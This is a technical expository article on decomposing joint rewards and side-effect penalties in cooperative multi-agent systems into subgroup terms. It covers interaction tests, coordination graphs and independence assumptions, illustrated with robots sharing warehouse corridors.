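# Splitting a joint reward or penalty over many agents into terms for subgroups

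## Joint rewards, joint penalties and what it means to split them

In a cooperative multi-agent system, several decision-makers, such as robots, vehicles or computer programs, share an environment and a goal. Designers often score their joint behaviour with a single number, which is a reward if they want more of it and a penalty if they want less. This score may depend on the combined actions of all the agents, and the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of agents. Researchers therefore try to write the score as a sum of smaller terms that each depend on only a few agents. Such a sum takes much less memory to store and is much easier to learn and optimise, but the true joint score may not equal a sum of this form.

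### Robots in a corridor

*Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) describes a warehouse where robots carry shelves between two locations. Each robot has a good model of its own task. One robot can take a large shelf through a narrow corridor without causing a problem, but when several do so at once, people can no longer get through. The robots' task reward doesn't account for this, so even robots that do their tasks very well will keep blocking the corridor. The literature calls such an unwanted change to the surroundings a negative side effect, or just a side effect.

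Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues (2024), in *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems Using Distributed Coordination*, ran experiments in a similar setting, with painting robots instead of shelf carriers, and put figures on it. More than one robot in a corridor costs 5, or 10 if a human is nearby. Those figures suit the warehouse too. For two robots with large shelves, and no human near the corridor, the penalty is:

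| | Robot 2 enters | Robot 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 enters | 5 | 0 |
| Robot 1 waits | 0 | 0 |

Some vocabulary is needed before going further. The state of the warehouse is everything that matters for what happens next: where each robot stands, what it carries, whether a person is near. A joint action lists the actions that all robots take at one moment, for instance (enter, wait). Reward and penalty are functions of the state and the joint action, and they score one moment only. For a longer view, planners use the Q-value. This is the expected total of reward or penalty if the agents take joint action a in state s and then follow a fixed rule of behaviour, their policy π:

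Q^π(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards and penalties count for less. With γ = 0.95, two robots that block the corridor now and again at the next step receive a total discounted penalty of 5 + 0.95 × 5 = 9.75.

The standard model for such teams is the decentralized Markov decision process (Dec-MDP). It consists of agents, states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states under each joint action, and one reward that all agents share. Each agent acts only on its own observations, although the team's combined observations would determine the state. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2000, online 2013) introduced the model and proved that finding the best joint policy for three or more agents is complete for nondeterministic exponential time. No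 algorithm can therefore solve every such problem in polynomial time, and the worst cases most likely take doubly exponential time.

This verdict does not apply to the robots' delivery work. Rustagi and Saisubramanian assume that each robot's next state depends only on its own state and action (transition independence), and that the task reward is a sum with one term per robot (reward independence). The problem then splits into separate single-agent problems, which Goldman and Zilberstein (2004, online 2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, treat as the simplest extreme of decentralised control. The corridor penalty makes these problems interdependent again, because the penalty when robot 1 enters depends on what robot 2 does.

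### Divisible penalties

The tie may be loose or tight. Choudhury and colleagues define a joint penalty R_N as divisible if it is a sum over subgroups of agents:

R_N(s, a) = Σ_l R_l(s_l, a_l)

In this formula l is a subgroup, s_l lists the states of its members, and a_l lists their actions. Subgroups may overlap. Suppose four robots work in neighbouring zones, and each neighbouring pair shares a corridor: robots 1 and 2 share A, robots 2 and 3 share B, robots 3 and 4 share C. The interaction graph shows which agents share a subgroup term:

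```
Robot 1 ---A--- Robot 2 ---B--- Robot 3 ---C--- Robot 4
```

If robots 1 and 2 enter A while robots 3 and 4 enter C, and a worker is standing in C, the joint penalty is 5 + 0 + 10 = 15. Robots 1 and 4 have no link because no term depends on both of them. A link may also join more than two agents. For example, a corridor that three robots use may need a three-way link. A graph with such links is a hypergraph.

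A penalty is a positive cost that the agents try to keep small, but sign conventions vary in this literature. Choudhury and colleagues map approved joint actions to 0 and disapproved ones to a positive number k, yet they have the agents maximise summed Q-values, which makes sense only if the penalties enter with a minus sign. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026) uses constraint rewards, which are generally zero or negative for costs such as collisions.

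For this definition, Choudhury and colleagues take the interaction graph as given and stipulate divisibility without testing it. They also assume that each agent's policy causes no side effects in isolation, that the agents who cause a side effect together are a small part of the team, that side effects are undesirable but not catastrophic, and that side effects follow immediately from the joint action.

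### Where the form comes from

The formula is older than its use for robots. In *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (2005, online 2012), Braziunas and Boutilier credit it to Fishburn's work on utility. Fishburn showed that a person's utility is a sum over groups of attributes exactly when the person is indifferent between any two lotteries that give each group's possible values the same probabilities. The corridor penalty fails this condition. Suppose a coin flip decides whether both robots enter together or both wait. In a second arrangement, the coin flip decides which robot enters while the other waits. Each robot enters half the time in both arrangements, but the expected penalty is 2.5 in the first and 0 in the second. The penalty therefore can't be written as the sum of one term for robot 1 and one term for robot 2.

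By 1995, AI researchers were already using such sums, but generally without justifying them by any independence between the attributes. Bacchus and Grove (1995, online 2013) supplied that justification in *Graphical models for preference and utility* and showed how to read the sum off an undirected graph of attributes. Guestrin, Koller and Parr (2001), in *Multiagent Planning with Factored MDPs*, used a coordination graph, whose nodes are agents and which links two agents if they must coordinate directly to optimise some local Q-function. Their example is a ring of four agents, with Q = Q₁(a₁, a₂) + Q₂(a₂, a₄) + Q₃(a₁, a₃) + Q₄(a₃, a₄).

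Nair, Varakantham and colleagues (2005), in *Networked Distributed POMDPs*, then applied this kind of structure to planning under uncertainty. In their example sensor network, two sensors earn a reward for tracking a target only if they scan the same area at the same time, and the team's reward is a sum over such pairs plus each sensor's own running cost. The 2024 definition of a divisible penalty follows their reward formula closely. However, the planner of a sensor network is given the reward, whereas the robots have to learn the penalty, which they do from human approval and disapproval in Choudhury and colleagues' method.

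### Why the groups must be small

Any joint function can be written as a sum of subgroup terms, because one subgroup may contain every agent and the function itself can be the only term. *Locality Matters* (Zohar, Mannor and Tennenholtz, 2021) similarly notes that a reward can always be divided among agents by crediting all of it to agent 1 and nothing to the rest. Such a decomposition is informative only if the groups are small and each term depends on little besides its members.

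If that claim holds, the split greatly reduces the number of values to store. Suppose ten robots can each move in one of four directions or wait. In any one state they have 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 joint actions. If the robots stand in a row and only neighbours interact, nine tables of 25 entries, one for each neighbouring pair, contain the same information as a single table with an entry for every joint action.

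| Groups among ten robots | Number of tables | Entries per table | Total entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring pairs in a row | 9 | 25 | 225 |
| All pairs | 45 | 25 | 1,125 |
| All triples | 120 | 125 | 15,000 |
| One group of ten | 1 | 9,765,625 | 9,765,625 |

Linking every pair of agents still takes little storage and computation, and Amaya-Corredor and colleagues do this for collision penalties. But according to *Action-Graph Policies* (2026), both grow exponentially with group size, so practitioners typically avoid groups larger than pairs or fall back on heuristics. In general, memory per agent falls from |A|ⁿ entries to at most |A|^(d+1), according to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), where |A| is the number of actions, n the number of agents and d the largest number of neighbours any agent has. For the row of robots, d is 2, so the bound is 125 entries per robot.

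Even a good split is not unique. Braziunas and Boutilier note that value can move from one term to another through a shared member. Suppose robot 2 appears in the terms for both corridor A and corridor B. If we add 3 to A's term whenever robot 2 waits and subtract 3 from B's term in the same cases, every total stays the same, but A's term now includes a penalty of 3 even when nobody is blocking the corridor. A single term therefore doesn't measure the harm done in its corridor. The graph is not unique either. Ding, Tang and Jing (2025), in *Action Dependency Graphs for Globally Optimal Coordinated Reinforcement Learning*, note that a valid coordination graph stays valid when one adds links to it, so the information is in the missing links.

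### Two meanings of "local"

Authors who call a subgroup term local may mean either of two things. In the coordination graphs of Ding and colleagues, a pair term Q_ij(s, a_i, a_j) depends on the actions of only two agents but on the state of the entire system. In the definition of Choudhury and colleagues, and in the reward formula of Amaya-Corredor and colleagues, a term depends only on the states and actions of its own members. Böhmer, Kurin and Whiteson (2020) move from the first meaning to the second in *Deep Coordination Graphs*. They begin with pair payoffs that depend on the full state and then, to make learning more efficient, restrict each payoff to what its two agents have observed and done.

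The members-only condition is stricter. Suppose robots 1 and 2 do twice the harm in corridor A when robot 3 has parked at the corridor's exit. A pair term for robots 1 and 2 can express this if it may depend on the full state, which includes robot 3's position. If the term may depend only on its members, the same penalty requires a term for all three robots.

The stricter condition makes the tables much smaller. Suppose each of the ten robots has 20 possible states. The team then has 20¹⁰, or about ten trillion, joint states, and with full-state terms each joint state needs its own 225 entries. With members-only terms, a pair needs 20² × 5² = 10,000 entries, so all nine pairs need 90,000. Full-state terms reduce the number of action combinations to consider, but not the number of joint states. A learning system can ease that problem by approximating the tables, but the split itself does not.

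Shared surroundings, such as a worker in the corridor, do not belong to any robot, but the members-only form can include them with little trouble. Choudhury and colleagues record whether a human is nearby in each painting robot's own state. Nair and colleagues add a separate component for the parts of the world that no agent can affect, and let every term depend on it.

### Three questions under one word

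The word "decomposition" also causes confusion because it has several meanings. The two 2024 papers on side effects both decompose a joint penalty, but Choudhury and colleagues split it into terms for subgroups, while Rustagi and Saisubramanian split it into a separate penalty for each robot. In papers on value decomposition, the word has a third meaning. It helps to keep three questions separate.

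A penalty is divisible if its one-step function, which gives the penalty at a single moment, splits into terms for subgroups. Whether it splits depends only on the penalty function, so an algebraic test can settle the question without any knowledge of how the robots move.

If the reward at each step is a sum of parts, the long-run value is also a sum, but in a weak sense. Zohar and colleagues define a partial Q-value for each part of the reward, and under a fixed policy these always add up to the joint Q-value. But each partial Q-value may depend on the whole state and the whole joint action. For example, robot 3 might stop in front of robot 2 and delay it, so that robot 2 reaches corridor A just as robot 1 does. The expected future total of the term for corridor A then depends on robot 3, even though the term itself does not involve robot 3. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues accordingly list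 transition independence and the splitting of the reward as separate assumptions, and they need both to obtain value functions that depend only on a group's own members.

A joint reward or penalty can always be divided among individuals, since the shares only have to add up to the total. When two robots block the corridor, equal division gives each a penalty of 2.5. Choudhury and colleagues use this method as a baseline. Rustagi and Saisubramanian instead base each robot's share on how much it could have reduced the penalty. Under equal division, entering gives robot 1 a penalty of 2.5 if robot 2 also enters and 0 if robot 2 waits, so robot 1's penalty still depends on what robot 2 does.

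## Testing whether a joint function splits, and into which groups

The algebraic test for divisibility is easiest to follow when each robot has only two options, to enter the corridor or to wait. Let f(S) be the penalty when exactly the robots in the set S enter. For two robots, compare the penalty for entering together with the penalties for entering alone:

m({1, 2}) = f({1, 2}) − f({1}) − f({2}) + f(∅)

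For the corridor table this gives 5 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 5. If it gave 0, one term per robot would be enough. For a group T of any size the formula is

m(T) = Σ_{S ⊆ T} (−1)^{|T|−|S|} f(S)

where |T| is the number of robots in T, and S runs through all subsets of T, including the empty set and T itself. With three robots, one takes the penalty for all three, subtracts the three pair penalties, adds the three single penalties and subtracts the penalty for nobody. The result is the interaction of T: the part of the penalty that needs every member of T and that smaller groups do not account for. Its order is the number of robots in T.

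Kang, Erginbas and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Understand*, use this formula, the Möbius transform, to explain the outputs of machine-learning models. In the film review "Her acting never fails to impress", the words "never" and "fails" each have a negative effect on the predicted sentiment, but the pair has a strongly positive interaction. The transform also has an inverse, which recovers the penalty for any set of robots by adding up the interactions of all the groups inside it:

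f(S) = Σ_{T ⊆ S} m(T)

### The test

The penalty is a sum of terms, one for each subgroup in a proposed list, exactly when m(T) = 0 for every group T that is not contained in any of those subgroups.

To see why, suppose first that the penalty is such a sum, and take a group T that fits inside no subgroup. The formula is linear, so we can apply it to each term separately. For any one term, T has a member, robot i, outside that term's subgroup. We pair each subset of T that lacks robot i with the same subset plus robot i. The term does not depend on robot i, so it has the same value for both subsets. The two values enter the formula with opposite signs, so they cancel. Each term therefore contributes zero, and m(T) = 0.

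If m(T) = 0 for every group T that is not contained in any subgroup, the inverse formula expresses the penalty using only groups that are contained in one. We can assign each of these groups to a single subgroup that contains it. Each subgroup's term is then the sum of the interactions assigned to it.

For the four robots in a row with corridors A, B and C, the test has eight conditions. The interaction must be zero for each of the pairs 1–3, 1–4 and 2–4, for each of the four triples, and for the whole team.

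Robot 2 belongs to the subgroups of both A and B, so the proof allows its single interaction to go into either term, and overlapping terms are not unique. Moving value between terms can reverse a ranking. In an example from Braziunas and Boutilier, a term's values for two choices of the shared attribute change from 10 and 5 to 5 and 10. One therefore can't tell from a single term which action is better.

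The groups themselves are less arbitrary. Once we take waiting as the starting point, the interactions are unique, and the largest groups with non-zero interactions form the sparsest valid list. Bacchus and Grove state a related lemma that if a function has one decomposition that avoids a group and another that avoids a second group, then some decomposition avoids both. This follows from the test because each condition sets certain interactions to zero, and the conditions can't conflict. A designer can therefore check proposed deletions from an interaction graph one at a time, in any order.

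### Four penalties

The four simple penalties in the table show how differently a joint function can behave. The team has four robots, k is the number of them in the corridor, and the logarithm is natural.

| Penalty | Interaction of one robot | Of a pair | Of a triple | Of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 for each pair in the corridor | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 if two or more are in the corridor | 0 | 10 | −20 | 30 |
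| 10 only if all four are in the corridor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 10 × ln(1 + k) | 6.93 | −2.88 | 1.70 | −1.17 |

The first penalty splits into pairs. Three robots form three pairs, and the penalties for those pairs add up to the full 30, so the group of three adds no further penalty. Collisions may well work like this.

The second penalty is a threshold, and it resembles the first as long as only two robots are present. With three robots the true penalty is 10, but the three pair terms alone add up to 30. The triple's interaction of −20 corrects the excess. In general, a group of k robots, with k at least 2, has an interaction of 10 × (−1)^k × (k − 1), so the corrections get larger with group size. Stopping at triples is no remedy. With four robots, the six pairs contribute 60 and the four triples −80, for a total of −20, which amounts to a bonus for blocking the corridor. (Simply dropping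 the higher orders is not the best way to approximate such a penalty.)

In the running example, the penalty that Choudhury and colleagues set for having more than one robot in a corridor is a threshold of this kind. It splits into pairs if only two robots ever use each corridor, but if three robots use corridor A, it needs a term that covers all three.

The third penalty has only one interaction, which involves the whole team, so any experiment in which at least one robot waits will show no harm. The fourth has interactions of every order, however many robots there are, because none of the successive differences of a logarithm is zero. The interactions shrink as groups get larger, but the number of groups grows faster. For ten robots, the single and pair interactions add up to about −60, while the true penalty is about 24.

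All four penalties depend only on k, the number of robots in the corridor. Similarly, the number of robots carrying large shelves determines the side effect in Rustagi and Saisubramanian's warehouse. For such penalties, all groups of the same size have the same interaction, so a team of n robots needs only n + 1 evaluations, one for each possible count. The penalty splits into terms for groups of at most d robots exactly when it is a polynomial in k of degree d or less. The first penalty is 10 × k(k − 1)/2, which has degree two, so it splits into terms for groups of at most two robots.

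### More than two actions

Robots usually have more than two options. The test extends to this case if each robot is given a reference action, such as waiting. For a joint action a, let f(a[S]) be the penalty when the robots in S take their actions from a and all others take their reference actions. The formula then uses f(a[S]) in place of f(S), and the condition m(T) = 0 must hold for every joint action a. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) describes the resulting sum as a constant plus a pure effect of each input, a pure effect of each pair, and so on.

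The test has to cover every combination of non-reference actions. Two robots carrying small shelves may pass each other while two carrying large shelves block the corridor, so someone who tested only small shelves would wrongly conclude that the function splits. With five actions per robot, one of them the reference, each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations to check.

The choice of reference action changes the numbers but not the result of the test. If entering were the reference action in the two-robot corridor, the constant would be 5, each robot's single interaction would be −5, and the pair's interaction would be 5, so the two robots would still need a joint term.

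If each term may depend on the full state, the designer runs the test separately in every state. If a term may depend only on the states and actions of its members, the designer must treat each robot's state and action together as one choice, with a reference choice such as "away from the corridor and waiting". In the earlier case of robot 3 parked at the exit, the penalty is 10 with robot 3 there, 5 without it, and 0 if either of the first two robots stays away. The interaction of all three is therefore 10 − 5 = 5, so the penalty can't be split into pair terms that each depend only on their members' states and actions.

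### The same condition in utility theory

Fishburn's condition on lotteries dates from 1967. He called it interdependent value additivity, but the usual term in AI is now generalized additive independence, the name Bacchus and Grove gave it. In the interaction formula, the subsets with a plus sign can form one lottery and those with a minus sign another, with equal chances within each. These are the kind of lotteries that Fishburn's condition compares.

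For three robots, the first lottery has four equally likely outcomes: all three enter, only robot 1 enters, only robot 2 enters, or only robot 3 enters. In the second, either nobody enters or exactly one of the three pairs does, again with probability one quarter each. For any two robots, ignoring the third, the four combinations of entering and staying out each have probability one quarter in both lotteries. If the penalty is 10 per pair, both lotteries have an expected penalty of 7.5. Under the threshold penalty, the expected penalty is 2.5 in the first lottery and 7.5 in the second. The difference, first minus second, is −5, which is the triple's interaction of −20 divided by four.

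An ordinary graph can't always represent what the test finds. Bacchus and Grove build their graphs from a simpler condition, conditional additive independence, under which a function has the form f(X, Z) + g(Z, Y). They point out that a sum of three pair terms over three attributes produces the same complete triangle as a function with a genuine three-way term. The order-three interaction distinguishes the two cases, but recording the result requires a graph whose links can join three agents.

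Fishburn also gave a formula for building the total from a few evaluations, using a default outcome that plays the part of the reference action. For corridors A and B it becomes

f({1, 2, 3}) = f({1, 2}) + f({2, 3}) − f({2})

With the usual numbers, the predicted value when all three robots enter is 5 + 5 − 0 = 10. If the observed value is different, the proposed split is wrong.

Later researchers used this structure to ask people about their preferences. *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* notes that the earlier procedure of Gonzales and Perny (2004) required people to compare complete outcomes, which is hard with more than a handful of attributes. Braziunas and Boutilier instead ask mostly about one group of attributes at a time, with the neighbouring attributes held at default values. They tested this on a car-rental problem with 26 attributes and about 62 billion configurations.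 Using 13 groups of at most five attributes, they needed only 378 parameters to represent preferences over all the configurations. In simulations with randomly drawn preferences, choosing each question by its expected value cut the initial error by at least half after 50 questions, whereas random questions cut it by no more than a fifth after 100. *Multiattribute Auctions Based on Generalized Additive Independence* (2014) lists further uses in mechanism design and in negotiation over several items. But the groups in the car-rental study were given in advance, and Braziunas and Boutilier consider methods for finding them to be of primary importance.

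### Which measures of side effects split

So far the penalty has been given as a table. In work on side effects, designers often derive it from a general measure of how much the agents have changed their surroundings, and the choice of measure affects whether the penalty splits.

A count of broken objects is easy to split. If only one robot can break each object, the count is a sum with one term per robot. If two robots can break the same vase, the count is 1 whether one or both of them hit it. Each robot has an interaction of 1, and the pair has an interaction of −1, which removes the double count. The groups are the sets of robots that can reach the same object, and these are often small.

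Other measures depend on what remains possible afterwards. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define the reachability R(x; y) of state y from state x as the best achievable expected value of γ_r^N, where N is the number of steps needed to get from x to y and γ_r is a discount factor. Without discounting (γ_r = 1), it is the highest achievable probability of ever reaching y. Relative reachability compares the current state s_t with a baseline state s′_t, for instance the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing in the last step:

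d_RR(s_t; s′_t) = (1/|𝒮|) Σ_s max(R(s′_t; s) − R(s_t; s), 0)

Here |𝒮| is the number of states, so the measure is the average loss of reachability over all states. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, propose attainable utility preservation instead. They choose a set of auxiliary reward functions R_i and penalise any change in how well the agent could pursue them:

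Penalty(s, a) = Σ_i |Q_{R_i}(s, a) − Q_{R_i}(s, ∅)|

In this formula, ∅ is the action of doing nothing. Both papers define their measures for a single agent. The natural way to extend them is to treat the team as one agent and define "doing nothing" as every agent waiting. This joint action is also a convenient reference action for the test.

Suppose a room has two doors, and each of two robots can permanently block a different one with a heavy shelf. A cleaning cart is outside, equally close to both doors. It can still enter if one door is blocked, but not if both are. An auxiliary reward is given for having the cart in the room, and the highest attainable total is V while at least one door is open. The attainable utility penalty is then 0 for either shelf alone and V for both together. The interaction between the two robots' actions is therefore V, and no sum of single-robot terms can represent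 it.

Relative reachability also has an interaction here, but its sign depends on which states the designer counts. If the state records whether each door is blocked and whether the cart is inside, there are eight states. Without discounting, all eight are reachable at the start. One shelf makes four of them unreachable, for a penalty of 0.5, and two shelves make seven unreachable, for a penalty of 0.875. The interaction is therefore 0.875 − 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.125. Each shelf is penalised for the loss of the states in which its doorway is clear, and some of those states are the same for both shelves. If the designer counts only whether the cart is inside or outside, the penalty is 0 for either shelf alone and 0.5 for both, so the interaction is +0.5.

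Even separate harms can interact under these measures. Suppose each robot stands next to its own vase, and consider only the states of the vases. Each broken vase halves the number of reachable states, so undiscounted relative reachability gives a penalty of 1 − (1/2)^k for k broken vases. The penalty is 0.5 for one vase and 0.75 for two, and it has interactions of every order. It does not split into one term per vase, but the logarithm of the share of states still reachable does, because that share is a product over vases.

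An older measure, unreachability, is worse in this respect. Krakovna and colleagues criticise it because it gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase or a hundred. The penalty therefore has a threshold at one robot, and the test gives interactions of +1 for single robots, −1 for pairs, +1 for triples and so on.

The penalty in attainable utility preservation can split if the designer chooses suitable auxiliary rewards. If each vase has its own reward, and only the nearby robot can affect that reward's Q-value, the penalty has one term per robot. But Turner and colleagues drew their auxiliary rewards, 30 by default, at random over whole states, so there is no reason to expect small groups. The absolute value in the penalty can also create interactions. If robot 1's action raises one attainable utility by 3 and robot 2's lowers it by 3, each action alone has a penalty of 3 but the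 two together have none, so the interaction is 0 − 3 − 3 = −6.

### What probing costs

A designer who has no formula for the penalty must evaluate combinations of actions one at a time, by running a simulation or asking a person. Twenty robots with two actions each have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, but testing all groups of up to three robots takes only 1 + 20 + 190 + 1,140 = 1,351 evaluations.

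These evaluations determine every interaction up to order three, but they can't rule out a harm that needs four robots. For any penalty that fits all 1,351 results, another fits them equally well but adds 1,000 whenever robots 3, 8, 11 and 17 enter together. The same problem arises at every order, so an arbitrary function must be evaluated on every subset of robots. One more test with all 20 robots is still worthwhile where it is safe. If the result differs from the sum of the known interactions, the low-order split is wrong, but a match doesn't prove the split is right, because higher-order interactions could cancel out.

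Using fewer than 2ⁿ evaluations for n inputs requires assumptions about the function. Kang, Erginbas and colleagues assume that only K interactions are non-zero, that each involves at most t inputs, and that they are scattered at random. The number of evaluations then grows in proportion to K × t × log n. Their method borrows from group testing, in which samples are pooled and tested together. Each batch of evaluations yields sums of several unknown interactions. When a sum contains only one non-zero interaction, the algorithm identifies it and subtracts it from the other sums, which may isolate another. In three prediction tasks with about 20 inputs each, a few thousand interactions reproduced the models' outputs almost completely. This is encouraging for models of text and medical data, but the tasks did not test joint rewards such as those involving corridors and doors.

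Noise is another obstacle. The interaction of a group of k robots combines 2^k evaluations. If each has an independent error with standard deviation 1, the error of the result has standard deviation 2 for a pair, about 2.8 for a triple and 32 for a group of ten. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, report that the 2024 algorithm fails in practice because it amplifies noise in this way. They replace the Möbius transform with a Fourier transform, whose coefficients average over all combinations:

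F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) Σ_S (−1)^{|S ∩ T|} f(S)

The same test applies to the penalty, which splits exactly when F(T) = 0 for every group T that is not contained in any one subgroup. SPEX handles about 1,000 inputs, whereas exhaustive methods can handle only about 20.

However, averaging can hide a rare harm. If 20 robots cause a harm of 10 only when all of them act, every Fourier coefficient is about 0.00001 in size, and about one in a million randomly chosen combinations triggers the harm. A method that keeps only the large coefficients will discard this harm.

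### Learning the groups from data

The newest methods reduce the number of evaluations by assuming more structure. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses the observation that in language models, sets with large high-order Fourier coefficients usually have subsets with large coefficients too. In two tasks, removing one member from a set with one of the largest coefficients left a set whose coefficient was also among the largest more than 80% of the time. ProxySPEX fits an ensemble of decision trees to the function's values on randomly chosen combinations, then extracts the interactions from the trees. It matches SPEX with about a tenth of the evaluations, but it does worse when interactions are few and lack this hierarchy. One such case is a light that starts on and is toggled by every robot that passes. The light ends up off if an odd number of robots pass, and knowing which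 robots in any smaller group passed does not help predict the outcome.

*H-Sets* (2026), a method for image classifiers, builds larger groups from interacting pairs, on the premise that every subset of an interacting group also interacts. Whether this works for robots depends on how one tests the pairs. Suppose a harm occurs only when robots 1, 2 and 3 all take a risky action. A test of robots 1 and 2 then shows an interaction only if robot 3 also acts, and if it waits, the search never reaches the triple. Pair tests should therefore include trials in which the other robots also take risky actions.

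*Beyond Interaction Scores* (2026) selects interacting pairs of input variables and tries to avoid false links. In a test with three true pairs, it found exactly those three in 19 of 20 runs and added one false pair in the other. It did equally well with 45 candidate pairs and with 435, the numbers that 10 and 30 agents would form. The study also shows how pairs can misrepresent larger groups. Of the 104 pairs labelled as true in its benchmark functions, 40 fall below 2% in size, and 38 of those come from splitting a higher-order term. For small or noisy datasets, *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) uses TabPFN, a model pretrained on tabular data. This method performed strongly on synthetic functions with a few interactions of order three or less. These methods were not designed for joint penalties, but they need only inputs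 and outputs, so one could apply them to records of joint actions and penalties. However, the records must contain the right combinations of actions. If robots 1 and 2 always enter together, no method can separate their interaction from their individual effects.

Researchers in multi-agent learning have their own methods for finding an interaction graph. *Heterogeneous Information-Bottleneck Coordination Graphs for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says the core open problem is learning a graph that is faithful to the task. According to its survey, existing methods keep a link if its score passes a fixed threshold or is among the k highest, if the pair's payoff varies enough, or if an attention mechanism gives the link weight. The paper's own method favours dense links within groups of agents and sparse links between groups.

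These scores do not test whether a joint function splits. Ding and colleagues note that single-agent terms can be merged into pair terms whenever every agent has a link. Under the rule based on varying payoffs, this can mislead, because a pair's payoff may vary widely only because robot 1's own action matters, even though the two robots don't interact. Applying the interaction formula to the learned payoff avoids this error, since the formula cancels any part that depends on one robot alone. These methods also usually learn long-run values, so a link may reflect how robots get in each other's way later and not a shared penalty now.

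Most of these graphs also consist of pairs. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Linear Coordination Graphs*, argue that summing pair payoffs severely limits which value functions a system can represent. They combine the payoffs with a non-linear network instead, which allows more complex functions but gives up the sum. *Pairwise is Not Enough* (2026) keeps explicit groups and uses links among any number of agents to plan paths for large teams. HYGMA (2025) changes such links by clustering agents into new groups as they act, whereas *HySTAR* (2026) keeps a sparse set of groups and adapts only the information that passes through them. For a corridor that three robots share, either approach can at least include the three-way link that the threshold penalty requires.

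## What the environment must be like

A penalty that splits into subgroup terms at every moment may still have long-run consequences that can't be split this way. Whether subgroup terms are enough for planning over time depends on how the agents' states change. Researchers have made several assumptions about this, from complete independence to influence between neighbours.

### Fully independent robots

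The strictest assumptions are transition and reward independence, which turn the robots' deliveries into separate single-agent problems. Becker, Zilberstein and colleagues (2004), in *Solving Transition Independent Decentralized Markov Decision Processes*, divide the state into a part s_i for each agent and an external part s₀, such as the weather or the time, which affects the agents but which they can't change. Transition independence then means

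P(s′ | s, a) = P₀(s₀′ | s₀) × Π_i P_i(s_i′ | s_i, s₀, s₀′, a_i)

and reward independence, in its usual form, means

R(s, a) = Σ_i R_i(s_i, s₀, a_i)

The problems are fully separate only if each agent also sees its local state completely and other agents can't influence what it sees. A planner can then solve each problem in polynomial time.

Transition independence fails when robots can block each other in a corridor. If robot 2 must wait at the entrance until robot 1 is out, robot 2's next position depends on robot 1. Goldman and Zilberstein give the example of two rovers that push the same obstacle from opposite sides. They also note that a rover with a flashlight can change what another rover sees, so their observations are not independent even if both move freely.

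Whether the assumption holds can depend on the level of detail in the model. In one example from Becker and colleagues, a grid square stands for a mile of airspace, which many drones can occupy without interfering with each other. A grid whose squares are as wide as one robot would not allow this.

Becker and colleagues keep independent transitions but drop reward independence. They add a bonus or penalty c_k whenever certain events occur in the histories of several agents. For example, two Mars rovers can visit the same site, where the data is worth 8 to each. The second set of data is partly redundant and the total value is only 12, so the joint term is −4. At another site the data is worth 5 to each rover but 15 together, so the joint term is +5. These are the pair interactions that the algebraic test computes. Because the agents move independently, the probability that all the events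 behind a joint term occur is a product:

V(π) = Σ_i V_i(π_i) + Σ_k c_k Π_{i in G_k} P(E_k,i | π_i)

Here G_k is the group of agents in joint term k, and E_k,i is the event that agent i must bring about. Suppose robot 1 is in the corridor at noon with probability 0.4 and robot 2 with probability 0.5. The expected penalty at noon is then 5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 1. But if robot 2 stays out whenever it sees robot 1 inside, the expected penalty is 0, so the product is wrong.

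The joint terms make planning harder than in the fully independent case. Becker and colleagues prove that the decision version of their problem is NP-complete, which is still much easier than the general Dec-MDP, which requires nondeterministic exponential time. Their model extends an earlier version from *Transition-Independent Decentralized Markov Decision Processes* (Becker, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2003).

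### Independent movement with subgroup rewards

The sensor-network model of Nair and colleagues also has independent transitions, but its reward is a sum of subgroup terms R_l. Under these conditions the long-run value splits over the same subgroups:

V_π(s, h) = Σ_l V_π,l(s_l, s₀, h_l)

where h lists what each agent has observed so far and h_l is the part that belongs to the members of subgroup l. To see why, consider the term for corridor A, which involves robots 1 and 2. At the last step, its value is simply the penalty in A. One step earlier, the planner has to average over the next states of all four robots. But the probabilities for robots 3 and 4 add up to 1 whatever robots 1 and 2 do, so robots 3 and 4 drop out of the calculation. The same argument applies at every earlier step.

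So if robot 4 changes its policy, the value of the terms that include robot 1 stays the same. Nair and colleagues call this locality of interaction. It lets agents that are not neighbours improve their policies at the same time without undoing each other's gains.

The result requires every robot to act only on its own observations, and these must not depend on the other robots. Suppose robot 2 lets robot 3 go first in corridor B whenever it sees robot 3 coming. The time when robot 2 reaches corridor A then depends on robot 3, even though nothing physical forces robot 2 to wait. Choudhury and colleagues derive a split of long-run Q-values from their divisible penalty. Their agents observe one another and choose their actions jointly, so the proof by Nair and colleagues doesn't cover this split.

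### Movement that depends on neighbours

A looser model lets each agent's next state depend on its neighbours. Qu, Wierman and Li (2019), in *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems*, write

P(s′ | s, a) = Π_i P_i(s_i′ | s_{N_i}, a_i)

where N_i contains agent i and its neighbours in a graph. In their example of an epidemic, a person's risk of infection depends on how many neighbours are infected. In a version with neighbours' actions, two users of a wireless network who send to the same access point at once both fail, so both data packets stay in their queues. This form also suits robots that queue for corridors, because whether robot 2 can advance depends on robots 1 and 3. The links in this influence graph mark effects on an agent's next state, whereas the links in an interaction graph mark shared penalty terms.

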